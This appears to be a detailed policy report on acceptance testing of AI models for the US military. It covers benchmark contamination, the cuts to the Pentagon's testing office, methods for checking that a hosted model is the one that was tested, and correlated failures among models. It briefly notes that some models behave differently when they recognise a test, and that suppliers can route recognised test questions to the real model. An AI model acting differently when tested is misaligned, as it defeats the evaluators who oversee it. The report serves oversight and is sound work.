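Published benchmark questions can leak into training data, since developers train models on huge amounts of web text. A model that can answer 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark will score 76% on it. An outsider without the training data can rarely check for such leaks. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

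Keeping test questions secret, as EdgeRunner does with its military test sets, makes them less likely to leak into the base model, but the supplier can still learn what works on its own test. An honest team might train 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of questions right in the long run, try them all on the same 142 questions, and sell the one with the highest score. If luck varied independently between versions, that one would score about 86% on average, despite being no better than the others. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real exaggeration would probably be smaller. Testing the chosen version on new questions would remove it.

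Suppliers also choose which results to publish. EdgeRunner reported its model's weakness in combat medicine and its refusals of the veterans' questions, but a less candid company could have left out the medical test and never asked veterans for questions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Defense Department relies on vendors' benchmarks because it lacks the methods and equipment to run its own.

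A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. If a maintenance report contains 50 facts and the summary keeps 49, a program that counts facts will score the summary at 98%, even if the missing fact is that a rotor blade is cracked. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not match performance in operations. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* suggests measuring, for example, decision time, targeting accuracy, detection of deception and whether a model adjusts its confidence when new information arrives.

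There is little public evidence of how much military AI's field results differ from its benchmark results. The most recent figures that Kane and Chaudhry found are from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared human analysts with Maven, a system that identifies objects in images and helps select targets. Maven was right 60% of the time and the analysts 84%, so Maven made two and a half times as many mistakes. The software has probably changed a good deal since, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed. Kane is a fellow in a scheme that places AI specialists in policy jobs, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Their case for more testing fits their employers' aims, but the comparison is the sort of result a buyer needs because it used the people the system would assist and the work they actually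 did.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires two sets of test data for many AI systems. Developers and testers share one set, so that both can measure a model in the same way. The testers keep a second, independent set that developers never see. It must represent real operations and include corrupted inputs and situations unlike those in the training data. Under the manual, testers also examine the model inside the complete system, with its human operators.

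An independent set like this prevents leaks and stops suppliers from tuning to the test. But if testers make half the cases unusually difficult, the model will fail more often in the test than in use. To estimate the failure rate in use, they have to weight each kind of case by its frequency in the operating profile.

The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes EdgeRunner's models and any other model that writes summaries. It states that an update will follow once methods for testing such systems have matured.

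### Who runs the tests

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most tests, and DOT&E checks that they designed each test properly, carried it out as planned and drew conclusions the data support. It also reports its own assessment to Congress.

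Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

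GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 126 authorised civilian positions before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that only 106 were filled. By January 2026 the number of positions had recovered to 45. The list of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after at least four years above 235. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. There were about two programmes per civilian position before the cuts and almost four afterwards.

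Hegseth's memo said the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The department also argued that the armed services should be trusted more to run their own tests. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, and that its scope had grown over the years (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing requirements among eight bottlenecks to military use of AI.

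Delay does harm in war, because troops without a new system must keep using the old one. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, when he said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade makes sense only if the department knows roughly how much risk it is accepting. A cheap, replaceable drone can reasonably go to troops after less testing than a model that helps choose targets.

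Critics object mainly to the loss of independence. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, said the people who build or manage a weapon may not admit that they tested it badly. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, summed up the incentive as "No testers, no failures". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that commercial AI models in particular need independent assessment to back up their makers' claims.

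GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told its auditors that they were covering more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The end of contractor support also cut off access to test data for about two months. Employees of a shrinking office have reason to stress the damage, but the staffing figures and the interruption are documented. GAO identified a greater risk of undocumented weaknesses in weapons but did not confirm a case in which one had reached troops, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

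The office disputes that its work has suffered. Its acting director wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. This has since become harder for outsiders to judge, because by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren (2026)). Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, also reported the removal. The members complained that the department had never produced an analysis to justify the cuts.

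The cuts may have had little direct effect on software from very small suppliers, because DOT&E concentrates on large weapons programmes. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on the department's fast track for new weapons. It would probably never have overseen a maintenance model from a 20-person company. The cuts would affect the model's buyer indirectly, by weakening the office's guidance and expertise. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, although the manual still needed procedures for generative AI.

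The department's Responsible AI office could also do the testing, but it is short of people too. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department's AI strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release, and a new board can waive testing rules not set by law.

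Thirty days is enough for a serious test if the cases are ready. Three mechanics working full time could check 2,995 maintenance summaries in about a month. The number of products is a bigger obstacle. If each of the roughly 40 applications on the Army's NGC2 platform contained a model that needed a test of this size, checking the answers would take ten people a year.

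## Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested

An acceptance test applies only to the model version the buyer tested. A buyer that has the model file can confirm the version by checking the file's hash whenever it installs or starts the model. The buyer should also run the model with the same settings and program as in the test, because some programs compress the weights while loading them.

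With a hosted model, the buyer has no file to check, and the supplier could publish the right hash while running a different file. Unless the supplier provides other evidence, the buyer can only use the model's answers to judge whether it is the one that was tested.

### Why a hosted model may not be the one advertised

Running a large model is expensive, and a hosting company saves money on any shortcut its customers don't notice. One is *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights need and often changes the answers only slightly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists others, including sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off part of a long document and reusing an old answer to a similar question.

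An honest company can also give customers something different from what was tested. Its engineers may set up the serving software incorrectly, or update it without realising that the answers will change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes these cases from substitution, because the provider believes it is serving the same model. If a small supplier's product sends questions to another company's hosted model, that company can change the model overnight without the supplier knowing.

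### An audit of nine hosting companies

Language models choose their words partly at random, so in *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared collections of answers instead of single ones. In their main experiment, they took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected about ten continuations of each from the service and ten from a copy of the published weights. A program lined up pairs of continuations and counted the positions where they matched. If two continuations from the same source match more often than two from different sources, the sources probably differ. The program can estimate how large a gap luck could produce by shuffling the continuations between the two collections many times and measuring the gap after each shuffle.

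In trials with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantised a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a version of Meta's Llama offered by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The false alarm rate was at most 1% per test, so chance would be expected to account for fewer than one of the eleven. Each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, does. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of those two, Together AI, passed. Liang co-founded it, but the researchers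 did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test doesn't show what caused the difference or whether it does any harm. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original model's, which could come from a different randomness setting as easily as from different weights. On programming tasks, the size of the difference predicted the change in accuracy only moderately well.

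The method needs a reference to compare answers against. Anyone can download Llama and use that copy as the reference, but the army has no independent copy of a private model that it uses only as a hosted service. For a private model, it can save several hundred answers during the acceptance test and compare later answers with those.

### Substitutions that are hard to catch

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this method and several simpler ones against suppliers who want to avoid detection.

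| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accurate at telling quantised models from originals, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It gave its family name at best, and a hidden instruction often made it claim another |
| Compare benchmark scores | Most quantised models scored close to the originals |
| Compare answers word for word with a local copy | In 100 queries, no service's answers matched the local copy's exactly |
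| Compare collections of answers | Failed when the supplier substituted only a fifth of the answers |

Exact matching fails because a server handles many customers' requests together, which can slightly change its rounding. That can change one word of an answer, which then alters everything after it. Cai and colleagues also had less success than Gao's team when they compared collections of answers. On smaller models, their test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

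Crude swaps are much easier to detect. Similar classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. But a supplier can defeat any test that uses familiar questions by recognising them and sending only those to the real model.

Some services report the probability the model gave each word. These probabilities are better evidence of which model is in use than the words alone, because even small changes to the weights shift them. However, a buyer needs the original weights for comparison, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not report probabilities.

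Newer methods deal with some of these weaknesses. An unusual setting shifts all of a service's answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them normal and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for these unlikely answers and reports that it detects low rates of substitution with few queries. For silent updates, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes asking questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, since a tiny change to the weights can change which one it gives. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the answers, which makes it cheap enough to run continuously.

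*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, and found more discrepancies. The models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically distinct from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

### How many questions reveal a worse model

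A buyer may not care about a change that leaves the model's accuracy intact. Measuring accuracy takes many more questions, though. Suppose the tested version of the maintenance model gets 92% of summaries right, and the army wants to know if a new version gets only 90% right. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. If each version summarises a separate random set of reports, the number needed per version is:

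n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.92 − 0.90)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 3,200 reports per version. Mechanics would spend about 535 hours checking one version's summaries at ten minutes each.

Testing both versions on the same reports takes much less work, because only the reports on which they disagree matter. If each version gets a separate set, one set may happen to be harder, and the formula has to allow for that. If the new version fails on 3% of reports that the old one got right, and succeeds on 1% that the old one got wrong, about 780 shared reports are enough to detect the decline. The army has already checked the old version's summaries, so it only has to check the new version's, which takes about 130 hours.

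Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a test in which a language model and a version converted to whole-number arithmetic answered the same 1,319 school maths problems. The original solved 54 problems that the converted version missed, and the converted version solved 31 that the original missed, a net drop of 1.7 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. If each version had answered a different set of 1,319 problems, the same drop would have been inconclusive, since chance would produce it about 8% of the time. Most of the drop came from a change in style. The converted version began 527 answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for the original, and such answers were wrong more often.

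Reusing test questions is risky when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier has a copy of every question after the first test. It could train the model on them or recognise them next time. The army can reduce this risk by replacing some of the test reports each time and hiding them all among real ones. A buyer that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have this problem.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A buyer that runs a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 46% chance of at least one alarm a year even if the model hasn't changed. After an alarm, the buyer should therefore run a second test on new questions before accusing the supplier.

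### Chips that report what they are running

*Hardware attestation* lets the buyer check what a remote server has loaded without relying on the model's answers. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the server's chip. As the server starts, the hardware records a hash of each piece of software, and it can do the same for the model's weights. The buyer sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against those of the version it tested. The buyer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected part of that server, because otherwise the supplier could send a report from one machine and answers from another.

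Nvidia offers this protection on its recent data-centre chips. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed a small Llama model on one such chip, the H100. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 2.9% fewer words per second, a loss that would hardly matter to a busy service, but it took 16% longer to begin each answer. With a single request, it was 15% slower overall.

The report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular files. The buyer must still trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and must know what the approved software does. If that software fetches a new settings file after starting, the original hashes won't reflect the change. Physical attacks are another serious gap, because the supplier under suspicion may own the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's documentation lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats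 the H100 doesn't protect against. A small supplier that rents its servers from a large cloud company would find such an attack harder, since it never touches the hardware.

### Mathematical proofs of what a model computed

A *cryptographic proof of inference* doesn't depend on the chip. The supplier publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights without listing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the buyer's prompt. The buyer can check the proof without having the weights, and a supplier that used different weights would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. A valid proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. The buyer must also trust standard cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof, and must make sure that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

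Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg's system, released in November 2026, proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself.

This overhead would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users. It might not matter for the maintenance model, because one proof costs about 6.4 cents. Proofs for 3,000 summaries a month would cost under $200, much less than having mechanics check the summaries.

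Other limits would trouble the army more. Each proof is about 135 megabytes. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and a recipient could work the weights out after roughly 20,000 proofs. At 3,000 a month, it would have that many in about six months. The supplier must also run a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary rounding varies from one machine to another. For the 32-billion-weight model, the whole-number and ordinary versions had the same first choice of next token only 86.3% of the time, so the army would need to run its acceptance test on the whole-number version.

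Anthropic released a similar system the same month, FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve hides the model's weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them. According to Song, producing a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to process the same text. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that each proof covers only one token of the reply by default.

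Some schemes save computation by checking only part of the model's run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that reveals the model's activity along selected paths through the network. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof. Song's design lets the supplier run its normal software and proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation afterwards. At the default setting, a supplier could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens takes 6.6 times as many samples.

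### Notice of changes and retesting

These methods can expose an unannounced change, but the army also needs a procedure for announced ones. The Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025), tells system owners to decide, before a model enters service, what would cause them to retrain it. It recommends *notification agreements*, in which suppliers promise to tell the buyer about certain events, and expects staff to test and document changes. Staff should also retest a model after fixing security flaws in the computers that run it, in case the fixes have affected its behaviour.

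The guide is advisory, and each part of the department chooses what to apply. A new model added to an approved system usually doesn't need a fresh authorisation, although staff must check that it brings no unacceptable security risk. The official who authorises the system isn't responsible for how well the model performs, so a worse model could pass this process if nobody else tested it.

A useful notice would give the new version's hash, what changed and why, the supplier's test results and the date of the switch. The guide doesn't specify how much retesting each kind of change requires. For the maintenance model, a sensible scale might be:

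| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New servers or serving software, same weights | A few hundred saved reports, plus speed |
| Quantised weights | Saved reports of every kind, including rare ones such as battle damage |
| More fine-tuning on the same base model | About 780 saved reports, some new ones the supplier hasn't seen, and a backdoor scan |
| Different base model | The full acceptance test |
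| Same model, new type of helicopter | An acceptance test on reports about that helicopter |

The army and the supplier could agree on these tests in advance, as the FDA does with makers of medical devices. Urgent security fixes need a faster process, such as a short test before installation and the remaining tests within a week.

### Monitoring, incidents and rollback

A model can get worse at its job even if its weights never change, because the job can change. This is one form of *drift*, and checking answers is a slow way to notice it. In the earlier example, the maintenance model's failure rate rises from about 0.6% in peacetime to 3.1% in war. A mechanic who checks 50 summaries a week would find about one bad summary every three weeks in peacetime and three every two weeks in war, so it could take several weeks to be sure that the rate had risen.

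Watching the incoming reports is much quicker than checking answers. If the share about battle damage jumps from 5% to 30%, the number in a week with 200 reports rises from about ten to about 60. That is enough to show that the acceptance test no longer matches the work, without checking any summaries. Checking answers is still necessary for problems that don't show up in the inputs, such as a faulty update.

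The Defense Department's guide calls for monitoring that can detect departures from a model's trained behaviour and attempts to flood it with junk data. It also requires security reviews at least once a year. An authorising official may accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored, but must justify this in writing. The guide sets no minimum accuracy and no schedule for measuring it, and leaves both to the department's AI office and system owners.

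When a mechanic finds that a summary left out a cracked blade, investigators need the original report, the summary, the model's version and settings, and the time the summary was produced. The army can log all of this for a model it runs itself. For hosted models, *AEX* (2026) proposes that the service sign a record linking each request to its answer. Song objects that this record is only a statement from the party under suspicion. The record is therefore poor evidence of which model ran, but the supplier couldn't later deny having sent the answer.

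The quickest response to a bad update is *rollback*, returning to the last version that passed. The guide recommends keeping previous configurations and suggests packaging models in *containers*, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It also lists removing old software after an update, so that attackers can't exploit known flaws in it. The army can do both by deleting the old version from working machines and keeping a signed copy in secure storage. It should practise rolling back, since an old model may not work with the newer software around it. Rollback won't help if the reports have changed instead of the model.

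### What a small supplier can deliver

A company of 20 people can do much of this at little cost. It can give every version a number and a hash, include the version number with each answer, keep the previous version available for several months, and name someone to receive incident reports. It can also promise, say, 30 days' notice of any change that isn't an urgent fix.

Testing is harder to fit in. The company's twenty people work about 3,200 hours a month in total, so checking 3,200 summaries for each monthly release would take about a sixth of their time. Reusing 780 reports would cut this to about 4%, but the company would still need people who know helicopters to judge the answers. Releasing less often, with more changes in each release, would help both sides.

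The company could offer hardware attestation by renting suitable servers, if it also let the army examine the serving software. It probably can't use cryptographic proofs yet. Solberg's code is free to use, but he has tested it on only three full-size models, all from the Qwen family. A start-up that builds on gpt-oss-20b would need specialists to adapt it. Delivering the model as a file avoids the problem, provided the army has computers that can run it.

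The company's promise to give notice of changes also depends on its own suppliers. If it built the maintenance model on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-20b, the base model stays the same until the company replaces it. If its product relies on another firm's hosted model, the company can pass on only the warnings that firm gives.

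## Reliability of systems built from many suppliers' models

Even if every component in a system has passed its acceptance test and nobody has changed it since, the buyer doesn't know how reliable the whole system is, because that also depends on how the components fit together and whether they fail at the same time.

### Chains and backups

The Army's NGC2 platform has about 40 applications. If a task needs 40 components to work, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96.1%, so roughly one task in 25 fails. For the whole chain to work 99.9% of the time, each component could fail only about once in 40,000 uses, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 test cases per component.

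Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding backups. Suppose the nuclear plant installs two leak detectors from different companies, and either can raise the alarm. Each misses 1% of leaks. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same leak with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both fail, such as steam fogging the cameras. These shared misses happen with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other misses are still independent and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, so both detectors miss about one leak in 925, roughly 11 times as many as before. A shared miss is an example of a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together for one reason.

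A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because the plant would still miss one leak in 1,000. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would help more, since two detectors together would then miss about one leak in 1,700. Backups also add false alarms, because any detector can raise one. To reduce these, the plant could sound the alarm only when both detectors agree, but it would then miss any leak that either detector missed.

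Common causes of failure matter much less in a chain, because two components that fail on the same task spoil one task instead of two.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent backups by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called *N-version programming*, all the versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

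The researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 27 programs did. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

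The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program, and these programs were often written at different universities. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working separately made mistakes on the same parts.

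Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the "casual programming process" and the use of "classroom programmers" in Knight and Leveson's experiment. He and his former students argued that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that such programs fail independently.

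The critics never showed that a better method would make failures independent, but voting did help. One program failed on about one input in 1,400 on average, and a vote among three failed on about one in 25,000. If failures had been independent, three programs with these individual failure rates would have failed together on about one input in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

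### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question of whether separately written versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents built on 23 models. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

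A single program failed 387 times on average and a vote among three failed 131 times, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for voting. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, which a buyer could have rejected after a longer acceptance test.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some fairly old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. The programs failed together more often on extreme inputs, where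 a backup would be most useful. No combination of models beat the best model on its own.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buyers are more likely to use models to answer questions than to write competing programs, and models often make the same mistakes when answering questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

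Models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. In a larger set of 349 models, a shared architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore find that they catch fewer of each other's errors than expected.

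A shared base model can make two products almost interchangeable. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer could not have predicted that similarity from the company names alone.

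Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models fail together:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and r is the correlation between the failures. In one test, 15 open models judged true and false claims, with probes reading each model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher. These models made many mistakes, so much of the overlap was coincidence, which a lower correlation can't remove. In such cases a more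 accurate second model may help more than one from a different family.

Correlation matters more when failures are rare. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.26 makes them fail together on about 0.27% of inputs, 27 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This figure is rough, because models that fail this rarely may have a different correlation.

Even accurate correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs implied. No vote or other way of choosing among these models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Because the estimate is based on only 17 problems, the true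 share of such problems could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The highest correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasters who never shared any data would also show correlated errors, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The correlations therefore don't measure how much the models have in common.

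### Many suppliers and a few base models

Suppose the army buys maintenance models from 12 small companies that build on three base models, with four companies using each. Two suppliers picked at random have a 27% chance of sharing a base model, and a fault in one base model could affect four products. A bill of materials for each product would let the army count base models instead of companies.

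The army can also measure shared failures directly by giving two models the same reports. If each model fails on 62 of 780 reports and the failures are independent, both should fail on about five of the same reports (62 × 62 / 780). If both fail on 25, the second model is a much weaker backup than it looks. The test can't show whether very rare failures are independent, because there would be too few to count. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that for this reason no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

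Using several suppliers still helps if one of them stops selling. The Pentagon learned this after a dispute over how it could use Anthropic's Claude models. Defense Secretary Hegseth barred them on 3 March 2026 and allowed six months to phase them out, according to The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some users resisted because they thought the alternatives were worse. The trade publication Capacity reported users' estimates that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, mainly because staff would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections to other software and revalidate the systems that relied on it.

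The US Department of Defense took about seven months to move from Anthropic's models to others. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

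Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude, said the switch to other models had not disrupted operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer, and Toh and Mullins want the military to rely less on private technology. Smooth operations also don't show that the new models make as few mistakes as Claude did.

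A spare that has already passed its acceptance test would make such a change much faster. For the maintenance model, mechanics would need about 500 hours to test a spare, plus about 130 hours for each later version. The spare could share the first model's base if the army holds the weights and is worried about the supplier closing or withdrawing.

### Parts that work alone but not together

A system can also fail when every part meets its own specification. Suppose the maintenance model returns a blank summary when a report contains no safety faults, as the army asked. Another company's program carries the summaries across the base and sends a blank field if the connection drops. A third company's scheduling software clears a helicopter to fly if its summary is blank. All three products could pass their acceptance tests, but a network fault could still allow a helicopter with a cracked rotor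 blade to take off.

An *interface failure* of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its navigation unit came from the slower Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 37 seconds after ignition, Ariane 5's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and the unit shut down. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so sharply that the rocket broke up. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the navigation unit's specification had not included Ariane 5's flight path. The unit had met its specification, so testing it against that specification again would not have revealed the problem.

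AI adds less visible connections of this kind. A company might tune its scheduling model on the maintenance model's past summaries. If those summaries exaggerated minor faults, the scheduling model may have learned to discount their warnings. Replacing the maintenance model with a more accurate one could then make the whole system worse, because the scheduling model would discount warnings that were now correct.

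Forty components have 780 possible pairs, so nobody will test them all. The buyer can list the pairs that exchange data and, for each one, specify units, formats, time limits and the meaning of a blank field. It also needs tests of complete tasks, from the mechanic's report to the decision about the helicopter, with some connections deliberately broken. The buyer should repeat these tests when a component on either side of a connection changes.

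### Designing for a bad part

Since some bad answers will get through, a designer can try to make them harmless. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. Neither system had to determine which program was correct, because each could switch to a safe state.

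For the maintenance model, a small program could search each original report for words such as "crack", "leak" and "corrosion", and check that the summary mentions them. If the model omits a safety fault from one summary in 1,000 and the program catches 90% of the omissions, only one summary in 10,000 gets through with a safety fault missing. The army can easily test the program by deleting faults from good summaries. If the program sends 5% of 3,000 monthly summaries to a mechanic, and each takes ten minutes to check, this adds 25 hours of work a month.

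A simple program like this is easier to examine than a model and doesn't share its training data, but the two can still share a weakness. If a mechanic writes "hairline split" instead of "crack", the model may omit the defect and the word list may miss it too. The program would then catch fewer than 90% of the model's real omissions, even though it caught 90% of the ones the testers created.

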